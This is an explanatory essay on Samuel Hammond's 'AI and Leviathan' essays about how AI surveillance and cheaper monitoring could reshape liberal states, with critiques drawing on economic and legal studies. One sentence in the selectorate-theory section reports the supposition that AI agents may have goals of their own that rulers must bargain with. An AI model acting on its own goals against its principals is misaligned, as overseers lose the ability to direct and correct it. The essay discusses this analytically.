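# Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan": AI, state capacity and liberal institutions

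## The essays and their starting point: powers of surveillance in everyone's hands

"AI and Leviathan" is a series of three essays by the economist Samuel Hammond about the effect of artificial intelligence on government. He published it in his newsletter, Second Best, in August and September 2023. The title refers to *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who do not trust one another can live in peace only under a ruler strong enough to enforce it. Hammond argues that AI makes it much easier to watch people, bargain with them and hold them to agreements, and that liberal democracy depends on these things being neither too easy nor too hard. He thinks liberal states may become surveillance states or lose their functions to private bodies even if AI systems do exactly what their users ask, and this worries him more than AI systems that disobey.

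The first part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) came out on 23 August and describes what happens when powers of surveillance reach everyone at once. Its subtitle is "the institutional economics of an intelligence explosion", though most of the economics is in Part II, published on 28 August. There Hammond links the size of governments to transaction costs and places liberal democracy in a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. Part III, published on 11 September, forecasts events into the 2040s on the assumption that the American government barely adapts. Hammond promised his own remedy in a Part IV.

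Hammond was born in 1991 and grew up in rural Canada and online. He was an anarchist through his teens and read libertarians such as David Friedman alongside futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. In 2015 he moved to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. By then or soon after, he had "learned to love the state", because he had concluded that a world without governments would quickly produce new ones as small jurisdictions merged with their neighbours or fell to them. He later directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, and then joined Lincoln Network as senior economist. Lincoln Network is now the Foundation for American Innovation, where he is director of AI policy and chief economist. His background explains why he addresses his warning first to libertarian-leaning technology enthusiasts, who want AI to give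 individuals more power and who may, he thinks, get a more oppressive world as a result.

### Hobbes's problem

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* after a decade of civil conflict. He asked readers to imagine people with no government, each free to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive, including killing. Hobbes thought such people are roughly equal in that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. So nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, and even someone who wants to live quietly has a reason to strike first at a neighbour who may be reasoning the same way. Promises do not solve this, since nobody enforces them. Hobbes's solution is for everyone together to hand over the freedom to do whatever they judge necessary to a sovereign, who punishes anyone who tries to take it back.

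In a 2023 podcast interview, the Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, Hammond restates the problem in economic terms. He describes the natural liberty to kill or strong-arm other people as a source of negative externalities, meaning harms to people who did not agree to them. In his view, governments exist to revoke such liberties, and people gain a fuller freedom in exchange. He argues that the more a new technology lets individuals do to one another, the more enforcement it takes to keep the peace. Where living side by side exposes people to great harm, he expects either civil conflict or draconian policing.

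"Externality" is a mild word for what Hobbes described, which was people living with no state at all. Factory smoke is also an externality, but a tax or a lawsuit can deal with it because a working state enforces both. Hammond's cases fall somewhere between, with a government in place whose laws and police were not designed for a new power. Whether that calls for a more powerful state or only an ordinary new law depends on how much damage the power does and how easily anyone can see it in use.

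### More information from the same signals

In Part I, Hammond describes AI as a microscope that "increases the information resolution of the universe". People constantly give off traces of themselves without noticing, and machine learning can now read many of them. It can identify a person by her walk even when she covers her face, and work out which keys she pressed from a recording of her typing. Researchers have also used the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals to work out people's poses through walls.

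Hammond uses information theory to explain why this works. Training adjusts a neural network to minimize the difference between its predictions and the data. This difference, usually measured as cross-entropy, shrinks as the network learns whatever regularities connect a trace to its cause. On this view, a large enough network will eventually extract any signal in the data. Newer methods can also find signals in old data. Astronomers have used them to discover new galaxies in old surveys, and Hammond points out that a password typed during a recorded video call years ago is exposed in the same way.

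The same reasoning implies a limit, since no network can recover information that a trace does not carry. Different keys make slightly different sounds, and a body in a room disturbs radio waves in ways that follow from physics. Lying may have no reliable outward sign, which makes it harder to detect. Yet Hammond writes in Part I that AI can turn a snapshot of a face into a polygraph "> 93%" accurate, and in the interview he said the accuracy from video alone was over 95%.

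The claim probably rests on results like those in *Can lies be faked?* (2022), a comparison of video datasets used in this research, which lists two systems that scored 93.08% and 93.61% from video alone. Both systems used a single collection of 121 clips from courtroom trials, with fewer than sixty speakers. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) had already noticed in *Deception Detection in Videos* that the same person often lies in all of her clips or tells the truth in all of them. If some of her clips are used for training and others for testing, a program can score well simply by recognising her. The collection also has a gender bias that a classifier can exploit. Its labels follow the verdicts, so a program trained on it learns at best which witnesses and defendants the courts believed. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a detector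 for remote job interviews whose high accuracy came from an even smaller study, with four participants.

Lie-detection programs are much less accurate on people and settings they have not seen. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model that takes in video and sound, and it beat earlier systems. Trained and tested within the same dataset, it was right 61% to 73% of the time. Trained on two datasets and tested on a third, it averaged about 60%, against 53% for the older system LieNet. They also built a new dataset from television shows in which two of every three contestants lie about their profession. Within a single country's show, their model averaged 62.6%, which is lower than the score from calling every contestant in the full dataset a liar.

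An open competition in 2026 had a similar outcome. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report that the best of 18 teams reached 71.35% on unfamiliar material and the next two about 57%. The two runners-up also scored very low on a second measure, which suggests that they put nearly every clip in the same class. Unaided people do only slightly better than chance, so 71% is real progress, though still far below 93%.

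The gap in accuracy matters more than it may seem, because most statements are honest. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. A detector that judges 93% of both lies and truths correctly flags 93 liars and 693 honest people. At 60%, it flags 60 liars and 3,960 honest people. Employers or police forces might still buy such a machine if they believed it worked, but the harm would then be false accusation rather than the radical transparency that worries Hammond. His general point does not depend on this example, since gait, typing and Wi-Fi do carry information, though so far people's thoughts and feelings are much less exposed than their movements.

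### The x-ray glasses

To show what such powers do to a society, Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has access to cheap, ordinary-looking glasses that can see through walls and clothing. The glasses also work on old photographs and videos. A society built around what visible light reveals becomes badly adapted overnight, even though nobody has broken into anything. Hammond sees three ways to respond. People can change their norms by embracing nudism and giving up the expectation of privacy. They can protect themselves with lead underwear and impenetrable walls. Or they can have the state ban or tightly regulate the glasses, which requires what he calls an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear and punish violators. He retold the story in a later interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, where he expected a mixture of the three and ruled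 out only that nothing would change.

Hammond argues that people could not just agree to leave the glasses alone because they face a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody defected than if everyone did. Hammond gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative, with Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

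| | Ben abstains | Ben uses the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann uses the glasses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben abstains, Ann gets 4 by using the glasses and 3 by abstaining. If Ben uses them, she gets 1 by using them too and 0 by abstaining. Ann is better off using the glasses whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so they both use them and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by abstaining. Hammond said of similar glasses, which would show whether the people you are with are bored, "my ideal world is where only I have the glasses and you don't."

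Each of his three responses changes different numbers in this table. New norms raise the payoffs of the people being looked at, because they no longer mind. Mitigation removes most of the gain from looking, though everybody has to pay for the lead. Enforcement subtracts a penalty from the payoff of anyone who looks. The dilemma also depends on people preferring a world where nobody has the glasses to one where everybody does. Hammond mentions that a wearer might spot a friend's thyroid cancer early. For people who value that above their privacy, universal use could be worth more than 3, in which case there is no dilemma.

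One objection to this logic is that glasses that see through walls also show who is wearing them. If AI makes everyone easier to watch, it makes the watchers easier to watch too, and people who expect to be caught may choose not to use the glasses. Let *p* be the chance of catching a user and *F* the penalty. Using the glasses then yields 4 − *pF* when the other person abstains and 1 − *pF* when he does not, so abstaining is the better choice in both cases once *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5, catching slightly more than one user in five is enough. Neighbours who deal with each other indefinitely may not need a formal penalty. If each would respond to a single violation by using the glasses from then on, abstaining is still the better choice as long as they give tomorrow at least a third of the weight they give today.

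So the slide into universal spying is not inevitable, but preventing it depends on catching the spies, and Hammond stipulates that access to his glasses is "near-undetectable". The same is true of several real cases. A microphone that records typing, a receiver that reads disturbed Wi-Fi and a program that goes over old footage all work passively, so a neighbour has nothing to notice. To raise *p* for these uses, someone would have to inspect private devices, which is already the x-ray Leviathan. The objection is stronger where spying ends in a visible act, such as blackmail, publication or a login with a stolen password, because police can investigate that act without looking inside everyone's glasses.

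### Rare misuse, common rules

Hammond acknowledges that most people would not misuse these powers, but he argues that even rare misuse can lead to general surveillance. He bases this on what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the "minority rule", in which a small group that cannot compromise ends up setting the rule for everybody. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts.

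Hammond's main illustration is American security after 11 September 2001. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Letters containing anthrax killed five more, and a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a plane. Americans responded in all three of the ways Hammond lists for the glasses. They fortified airports and borders, they passed the Patriot Act and paid for new surveillance, and they grew used to being screened. Hammond thinks they overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 additional road deaths in the following twelve months. The security measures stayed in place after the fear faded, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

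Peanut bans spread because they barely inconvenience the majority. Airport screening is slow and undignified for every passenger, but it spread because the attacks were terrifying and officials had a great deal to lose from another one. Other rare harms have produced no general rule. Hammond remarks in the Cognitive Revolution interview that Americans never know who around them has a gun, and decades of shootings have not led the country to disarm or to search people at every door. A few offenders seem to determine the rule for everyone when protection is little trouble for most people or dread is high, and when no organised group stands in the way. AI affects the first condition because a camera that checks faces as people walk past is less trouble than a queue and a pat-down. Screening may therefore spread, as peanut bans did, to places where searches would once have been intolerable. Hammond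 fears that more and more shared spaces will come to operate like airports.

Hammond wants to speed up defensive uses of AI, so that mitigation becomes easier than repression, and Part I is expressly "not an argument for pausing AI development". He disagrees with people who want to publish every powerful model as soon as its training ends. He considers open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he argues that if the means of attack spread faster than the defences, the backlash could bring about the AI Leviathan that advocates of openness fear most, a state that keeps order through pervasive AI surveillance. He sees a "huge middle ground" between these advocates and those who want AI models licensed the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs.

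In the interview, Hammond says that a language model with 70 billion parameters (mid-sized at the time) seemed to him no threat, and that releasing it was probably useful for safety research. He is more wary of models that can reliably detect lies or love from a face, or see through walls, and asks what the rush is to put them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He favours "slow rolling" such releases, but admits that this would only delay their spread, because the computing power needed to build them keeps getting cheaper.

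The case for delay therefore depends on what defenders can do with the time. They can shield rooms or redesign routers against Wi-Fi sensing, but it is hard to think of a defence against gait recognition, since few people can change how they walk. Delay also has a drawback that Part I mentions only in general terms. Until a tool is released, only a few companies and governments have it, and Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts in the Center for Humane Technology interview, described glasses that only the government owns as a kind of dystopia in themselves. Slow release suits tools that have a known defence and that no police force already uses, and there are fewer of these than Hammond lists.

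### The printing press as precedent

Hammond uses the printing press as historical evidence that an information technology can badly destabilise a state. In Part III, his "null hypothesis" is that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising. By his account in Part I, the English Civil War broke out just as printed output took off. Print spread dissent and made people aware of how differently their neighbours thought. Then in 1643, he writes, Parliament's legal controls over the press "all but collapsed", leaving an unregulated market where religious radicals could find one another and organise.

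The date is wrong, because 1643 is the year censorship returned. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court at the centre of press censorship, in July 1641. Censorship lapsed in practice, and publishing rose at once. The Civil War began in August 1642. In June 1643 Parliament restored licensing before publication, partly to suppress royalist propaganda and check the ideas of religious sects. John Milton wrote *Areopagitica*, his defence of unlicensed printing, against this order in 1644.

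Correcting the date helps Hammond's argument by placing the collapse of censorship a year before the war rather than during it, but it also exposes a problem. The Parliament that abolished the Star Chamber was already in open conflict with Charles I, who had summoned it because a failed war against the Scots had left him without money. The crisis therefore produced the free press of 1641 before the press could make the crisis worse. In *The Causes of the English Civil War* (1990), Conrad Russell attributed the war mainly to the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms with different churches, religious division, and a royal financial system worn down by inflation and the cost of war. Print could inflame these problems, but it didn't create them. The Dutch Republic, a centre of European printing, went through the 1640s without a civil war.

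Economists have found firmer evidence that print changed societies, but over longer periods. Jeremiah Dittmar, whose work on printed books Hammond cites, estimated in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that cities with presses in the fifteenth century grew 60% faster in the sixteenth than similar cities without them. Jared Rubin, in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. To separate the effect of the press from whatever else made a city receptive, he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. Rubin's result supports a link from print to religious division, and so indirectly to the wars that followed, but it does not establish how long such effects take. The English Civil War broke out about 165 years after William Caxton set up the first press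 in England, and a process that slow gives little guidance on what AI will do to governments within twenty years.

In England, enforcement was the first of the three responses and lasted longest. After the monarchy returned, Parliament passed a new licensing act in 1662, and licensing continued, with interruptions, until Parliament let the act expire in 1695. By then the state was much richer and better organised than it had been when it lost this control in 1641.

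## Why cheaper monitoring could weaken liberal governments

Cheap surveillance might seem certain to make every government stronger. In Part II of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond expects it to strengthen China's government and weaken liberal ones. His argument has four premises:

1. The size and scope of a state depend on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners and information, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcing agreements.
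2. AI cuts these costs steeply.
3. Constitutions keep liberal states from the most invasive uses of AI, while private organisations are freer to adopt them.
4. AI spreads faster through the private sector than through government.

In the text republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond concludes that AI will probably bring "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society". He makes an exception for China, whose rulers face no comparable limits on surveillance.

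### Coase's theory of the firm, applied to governments

The first premise comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market takes time and money. A company that needs a job done has to find a contractor, negotiate the price and check the work. When this is too much trouble, it hires and supervises an employee instead. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A private road builder might have to bargain with hundreds of landowners, any of whom could hold out for more money, whereas a government can take the land and compensate them. People who breathe a factory's smoke could in principle negotiate with its owner, but a tax on smoke is easier to arrange. On this view, governments grew with industry because industrial life produced more problems that people could not settle by bargaining.

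In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hammond explains how AI lowers these costs. A model that understands images can watch a camera feed and report crimes. An AI agent that does exactly what its employer asks needs little supervision and never steals from the business. He also imagines an "Inspector General GPT" that could report on corruption across the civil service. That would help the government, so we can't tell from the first two premises alone whether states will grow or shrink.

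Coase saw the same ambiguity in the telephone. An invention can make it cheaper both to manage work inside an organisation and to buy it from outside, and the organisation grows or shrinks depending on which cost falls more. Suppose a service costs a government 60 to run and would cost private parties 100 to arrange among themselves. If AI halves both costs, they become 30 and 50, and the government keeps the service. If private parties use AI well enough to cut their cost to 25, while a slow government only cuts its own to 50, the service moves into private hands. Hammond's conclusion therefore depends on the last two premises, about constitutions and the speed of adoption.

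### What railroads did to the federal government

Hammond's evidence for the first premise is *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, a study of the American federal bureaucracy by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. The working paper used the spread of both railroads and telegraph lines, but the final version (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) uses only railroads.

In the early nineteenth century, politicians in Washington could barely monitor their officials. One collector of customs in New York took an estimated $1 million or more in bribes and embezzled funds. In 1850, an inspector in a typical customs district needed about 148 hours of uninterrupted travel to visit every office and report back. Politicians therefore appointed people they trusted personally, but the supply of such people was limited.

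Mastrorocco and Teso digitised 15,801 pages of federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905 and worked out where each person was employed, leaving out the army and the Post Office. The staff they counted grew from 917 in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. They then estimated the travel time from Washington to every county in each decade.

Railroads also made places richer, and richer places attract officials anyway, so Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties that gained similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets but different reductions in travel time to Washington. Shorter journeys made a federal presence more likely. They estimate that if travel times had never fallen, the share of counties with a federal official would have been 14.5 percentage points lower by 1900, a drop of about a quarter. Faster travel to other large cities made no difference.

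Supervision seems to have been part of the reason. The effect came mainly from tax-collecting bureaus, where officials had plenty of opportunity to cheat. Faster travel to Washington also reduced staff turnover and made colleagues less likely to share a surname, which suggests that offices relied less on family ties. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that better communication may also have helped Washington solve problems for its local offices.

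Railroads also gave the government more to do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes an 1871 collision near Boston that killed 29 people, and explains how railroads could avoid one state's price controls by charging more for journeys across its borders. Such problems led Congress to create the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. A comparison between counties cannot measure how much of the government's growth came from new national problems like these.

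Cheaper monitoring enlarged this state, but Hammond expects AI to shrink its successor. He thinks AI will let private companies take over much of what regulators do, as ride-hailing companies did with taxi commissions. Companies used the railroads too, but could not use them to take over the collection of customs duties.

The study is also about a government monitoring its own officials rather than its citizens. Hammond connects the study to what the anthropologist James C. Scott called legibility, or how far a state can see and measure its society. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott described how governments imposed permanent surnames, land registers and standard measures so that they could tax and conscript people. Mastrorocco and Teso mention legibility as a separate problem. A tax office may be honest yet know little about taxpayers, and a corrupt police force may know a great deal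 about dissidents. Their results are good evidence that AI could improve the civil service, but much weaker evidence about how it would affect everyone else.

The number of officials also doesn't measure a state's power very well, because a government with AI could control more while employing fewer people. Hammond points out in Part II that AI could let regulators write rules of "fractal specificity", and that bureaucracies could shrink at the same time because compliance would become automatic.

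### What the Constitution forbids

To illustrate the third premise, Hammond imagines a lie detector that is right 99.999% of the time. American courts could not force defendants to use it, because the Fifth Amendment protects them from having to testify against themselves. The amendment does not bind private organisations. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once a secret recording of a worker's face was enough to detect a lie.

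The Fifth Amendment covers much less than this example suggests. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), a doctor drew blood from a driver on police orders, over the driver's objection. The Supreme Court ruled that the amendment protects only testimony, and that blood is physical evidence. By the same reasoning, the amendment does not protect the way someone walks or the shape of their face. The Court added that lie detectors might be different, because they measure the body's responses to questions. Hammond therefore picked one of the few kinds of monitoring that the amendment may restrict, and even then only when the state compels the answers.

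The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, is a more serious obstacle. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera, at least while such devices were not "in general public use". If everyone owned Hammond's x-ray glasses, police could argue that they no longer needed a warrant to use them. The spread of AI through the private sector could then loosen the limits on the state, even though Hammond expects the private sector to adopt AI faster than the state does.

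Agencies can also buy information they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a suspect's phone-location records, but the case concerned records the government had compelled phone companies to hand over. Dean Ball, a colleague of Hammond's and a former White House adviser, described the open market for such data on EconTalk (2026). A weather app, for example, asks for its users' location, and its owner sells the records. Ball said that under much of national security law, an agency that buys them is not conducting surveillance. Most people were protected because human analysts had no time to study the records, but AI can do the work of millions of analysts. The laws meant to prevent mass surveillance of innocent people have not changed, as the political scientist Yascha Mounk noted in a similar conversation.

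### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested who restrains the government. By Ball's account, the Pentagon agreed in 2024 to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for classified work. The contract ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in 2025 and kept both restrictions. Later that year, it decided it could not accept them and demanded that the contract allow "all lawful use".

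Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to forbid them from doing any business at all with Anthropic. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached an agreement in principle with the Pentagon without the same contractual limits, and said its technical safeguards could make the model refuse such requests.

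Hammond's account fits part of this story. Claude was then the only language model available on classified systems, so the government depended on a private supplier for a capability it lacked. But his third premise is that private organisations do the surveillance that the law denies to the state. In this case the law allowed a good deal of surveillance and the state wanted to be free to do it, but a private company refused. The government could also turn to another supplier and threaten the first one's business, which hardly suggests a weakened state.

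### Who adopts faster

Hammond had good reasons in 2023 to expect governments to adopt AI slowly. He noted that some of the tax authority's computer systems dated from the Kennedy administration. A company will give an employee other work if AI takes over their monthly report, but government jobs are harder to change. Lawsuits and reviews also slow decisions. However, he noticed that Microsoft could get around these obstacles, because it already supplied much of the government's software and could add AI to programs that officials used every day.

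Federal agencies have since adopted AI faster than his argument would suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that eleven agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. A Census Bureau survey found that just under 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in the late summer of 2025. The two sets of figures cannot be compared directly, because one counts uses and the other counts firms, but they make it hard to maintain that AI was spreading rapidly through the private sector while government adoption stalled.

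It is easier for an agency to acquire AI than to reorganise its work around it. An agency can give every employee a chatbot and still take years to approve a building, and Hammond worried mostly about delays of this kind. Adoption may also differ between parts of the same government. The Pentagon, which had a language model for classified work by 2024, is subject to fewer public procedures than an agency that issues permits. A liberal state could therefore become much better at surveillance while its public services remain slow. A single prediction that the state will weaken obscures this possibility.

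### The narrow corridor

Hammond doubts that a weaker government would leave people freer, and he takes his reasons from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only where state and society roughly balance each other. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, while one that is too weak relative to society cannot protect people from one another. In the corridor between these extremes, citizens keep demanding more of the state, and the state becomes more capable to meet their demands.

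Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, both mountainous countries with a history of strong local loyalties. Switzerland divides power among 26 cantons within a working federal order and regularly ranks near the top of freedom indices. In Afghanistan, clans and difficult terrain kept the central state weak, so the Taliban could gain support by offering order along with harsh religious rule.

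The contrast shows that decentralisation alone does not produce liberty. It is weaker evidence for the corridor, because Afghanistan was also invaded by the Soviet Union and by an American-led coalition. Acemoglu and Robinson also offer no independent measure of how powerful a state or a society is, so it is tempting to place a country in the corridor because it is free and then explain its freedom by its place there. This makes their framework better at describing past failures than at predicting new ones.

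The argument also treats "society" as a single force, although voters, clans, churches and companies have different interests. If AI weakens governments relative to the rest of society, most of the power they lose could go to a few companies. Ordinary citizens might then be weaker relative to both governments and those companies.

Hammond has since put more weight on the risks of both despotism and state failure, and he warned of both in a 2025 paper with Justin Bullock and Séb Krier. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said that AI strengthens security agencies and also gives individuals the powers of a CIA agent. He also said that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with a simple forecast of weaker governments.

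### Rulers who need fewer people

Other writers think the main danger is that AI will make rulers stronger. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use selectorate theory to explain why this matters. The theory distinguishes everyone who has some say over who rules from the smaller "winning coalition" whose support keeps the ruler in power. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If he needs the loyalty of 1,000 generals and officials, he can give them $1 million each. If he needs the support of 50 million voters, he can give them only $20 each, and would do better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use.

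AI could shrink the coalition a ruler has to keep happy almost to nothing, because loyal AI officials and soldiers could replace its members. Goldstein and Salib discuss this possibility in an interview about their Forethought paper, *Liberalism Forever*. It draws a different conclusion from Hammond's second premise, that AI removes the problem of agents who do not do as they are told. Hammond is thinking of lazy contractors and corrupt officials, but a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is also such an agent, and refusals like this have brought down dictatorships.

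Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument further. He argues that once machines can do the work, elites have less reason to pay for public education or support people who have lost their jobs. In this scenario, which he presents as unlikely but catastrophic, competition between countries also turns the leading AI companies into partners of the security state. Hammond's last two premises depend on a clear line between government and the private sector. That line largely disappears in Carvalho's scenario, so faster spread of AI through those companies would make the state stronger.

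Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic. They point out that new technologies may also give citizens more dangerous weapons, so rulers might have more to fear from their citizens. They add that AI agents may have goals of their own, in which case a ruler would have to bargain with the agents too. They also see no obvious reason why the many groups that share power in a democracy would agree to give it up for good.

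The reply about AI goals does not help with Hammond's scenario, because he assumes AI systems do what their users ask. The reply about weapons may make matters worse, since he expects frightened governments to respond to dangerous citizens with repression. The point about shared power is better, but sharing power protects only countries where elections and courts still work, and a ruler could start with control of the army, without everyone's consent.

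*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, provides direct evidence of AI helping an autocracy. It combined records of facial-recognition purchases by Chinese local governments with reports of unrest, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after protests. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had already invested in facial recognition, which suggests that the technology suppressed some protests. The companies that won these contracts went on to produce more software, including for commercial customers. This supports Hammond's expectation that AI would strengthen the Chinese state. The effect has limits, however, since people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions in November 2022.

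### Perfect enforcement

A liberal government could become oppressive without new powers. On *ForeCast* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Hammond argued that perfectly enforcing existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian".

Legislators write many laws on the assumption that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one speeding driver in a thousand. Speeding then costs 20 cents a trip on average. If cameras catch everyone, it costs $200 a trip, although nobody has changed the law. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a hypothetical government that goes further and sends people constant personal instructions on how to cross the street or what they may write online. Prosecutors can use any instruction a person ignores as evidence against them.

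Imperfect enforcement also lets people live in ways that the law later accepts. Gay couples lived together for decades in American states that criminalized sex between them, and their example helped change public opinion. If the police had caught every offence, far fewer couples would have dared to live together.

Constitutional rights restrict how police collect evidence and what legislatures may prohibit, but they do not generally forbid a government to enforce a valid law every time someone breaks it. Legislatures could respond by reducing penalties and repealing laws that they never expected anyone to obey completely. Several American states have already banned speed cameras, but reviewing thousands of other offences before AI makes them enforceable would be much harder.

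## The forecast that public functions pass to private providers

In Part III of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond predicts that governments that are slow to adapt to AI will break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Private organisations will take over the rest, including protection against people who misuse AI. Hammond calls this techno-feudalism. In a 2023 Future of Life Institute interview, *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he said that he uses the word descriptively and that some people would prefer such a world. He imagines an order made up of clubs, meaning gated places and platforms that set their own rules, watch their members and keep everybody else out. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call a state an "absent Leviathan" when private actors with advanced AI have eroded its legitimacy.

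### From taxi commissions to Uber

Hammond's main example is ride-hailing. A passenger getting into a stranger's car wants a competent driver and a fair price. City commissions used to provide both by examining drivers, licensing cabs and setting fares. Uber and Lyft instead use apps that match drivers with passengers and fix the price in advance, so nobody has to search or haggle. After the trip, the driver and passenger rate each other, and anyone whose rating falls too low loses access. Hammond calls this rating a social credit score. In his view, lower transaction costs produced a small "regime change", from a public commission to competing private platforms.

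Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. The starting figure is right, since in 2015 taxis made roughly 450,000 trips a day, or 88% of the total, and ride-hailing apps made 60,000. By 2018 taxis made about 285,000, or 29%, and the apps 700,000. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City* puts the apps at 74% in 2019, which leaves about a quarter for taxis. Taxis lost about half their passengers, which is less than even this drop in share suggests, because the total number of trips roughly doubled.

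Hammond is also wrong about who governs the market. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission kept control of it when the platforms arrived. Its 2018 factbook lists Uber, Lyft, Juno and Via among the companies it licenses, and it licenses their drivers and vehicles too. That year the city limited the number of for-hire vehicles. The commission also obtained the apps' trip records. "It used to be the apps had all the information, and we didn't," its acting head said in Fox 5 NY's *A look at the impact ride-sharing has had on NYC's taxis*. Passengers now have private ratings as well as public licences, and the regulator knows more about the streets than it did when it regulated only taxis.

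### Airports, farms and neighbourhoods

Hammond uses airports to illustrate a gated private order. Travellers put up with face scanners and pat-downs they would resent on the street, because they chose to come in. He thinks private organisations are well suited to running such places because they do not have to respect people's rights in the way a government must, and because competition and explicit contracts make them easier to trust. They can also turn people away, as casinos and comedy clubs already do.

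American airports do not fit this forecast well. Hammond notes that public bodies own most of them, but he does not mention that federal officers screen the passengers at nearly all of them. Before the September 11 attacks, airlines hired private contractors to do the screening. Congress responded to the attacks by giving the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration.

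His case for private inspection is better. An inspector from the Department of Agriculture may visit a farm once every few years with a checklist, whereas cameras could watch all day and raise an alarm when someone sneezes on the conveyor belt. If the government is slow to install them, a private "AI underwriter" could sell the cameras, write the standards and certify the farms that meet them. Hammond expects similar underwriters for workplaces and consumer products. (Federal meat inspection is already much closer than this, since inspectors have to examine every animal at slaughter.)

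Cameras would give the underwriter more information, but they would not ensure that it certifies farms honestly. If farms pay for their own certificates, they can choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Hammond predicts in Part III that automated compliance will eliminate "the problem of asymmetric information outright", but shoppers would still have to trust a company whose customers are the farms.

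Schools and policing change later in the forecast. Cheap AI tutors draw families out of public schools and into high-tech boarding schools or small collectives run from home. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link their cameras, and residents get an alert when a camera recognises a known thief's walk. Thieves stop coming, but presumably go to neighbourhoods that cannot afford the system. Each gated community would then deal with a negative externality partly by pushing it onto its neighbours, and Hammond says governments exist to solve this kind of problem.

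### Overloaded courts and regulators

Hammond expects public bodies to lose functions through competition and also because people could overwhelm them without breaking any rule. He compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which so many requests reach a website that it stops working. If everyone had an AI lawyer, he told the Center for Humane Technology, everyone could sue everyone else all the time, and the courts would have to adopt AI judges to keep up. In Part III, which dates this to 2032–2035, the courts sort disputes by type, and many civil and commercial cases go to private arbitration, where an AI judge reads terabytes of evidence and rules in an afternoon. Meanwhile, AI accountants make tax returns so convoluted that the government audits far fewer of them.

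The flood of lawsuits seems to have started early. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They filed about 23,000 suits a year before 2023, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 in 2026 by May. The growth came in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases.

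Each case also involves more work. Shah and Levy counted the motions, responses and orders that courts recorded in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By mid-2025 the total was 158% above its average before AI, and the cases did not end any sooner.

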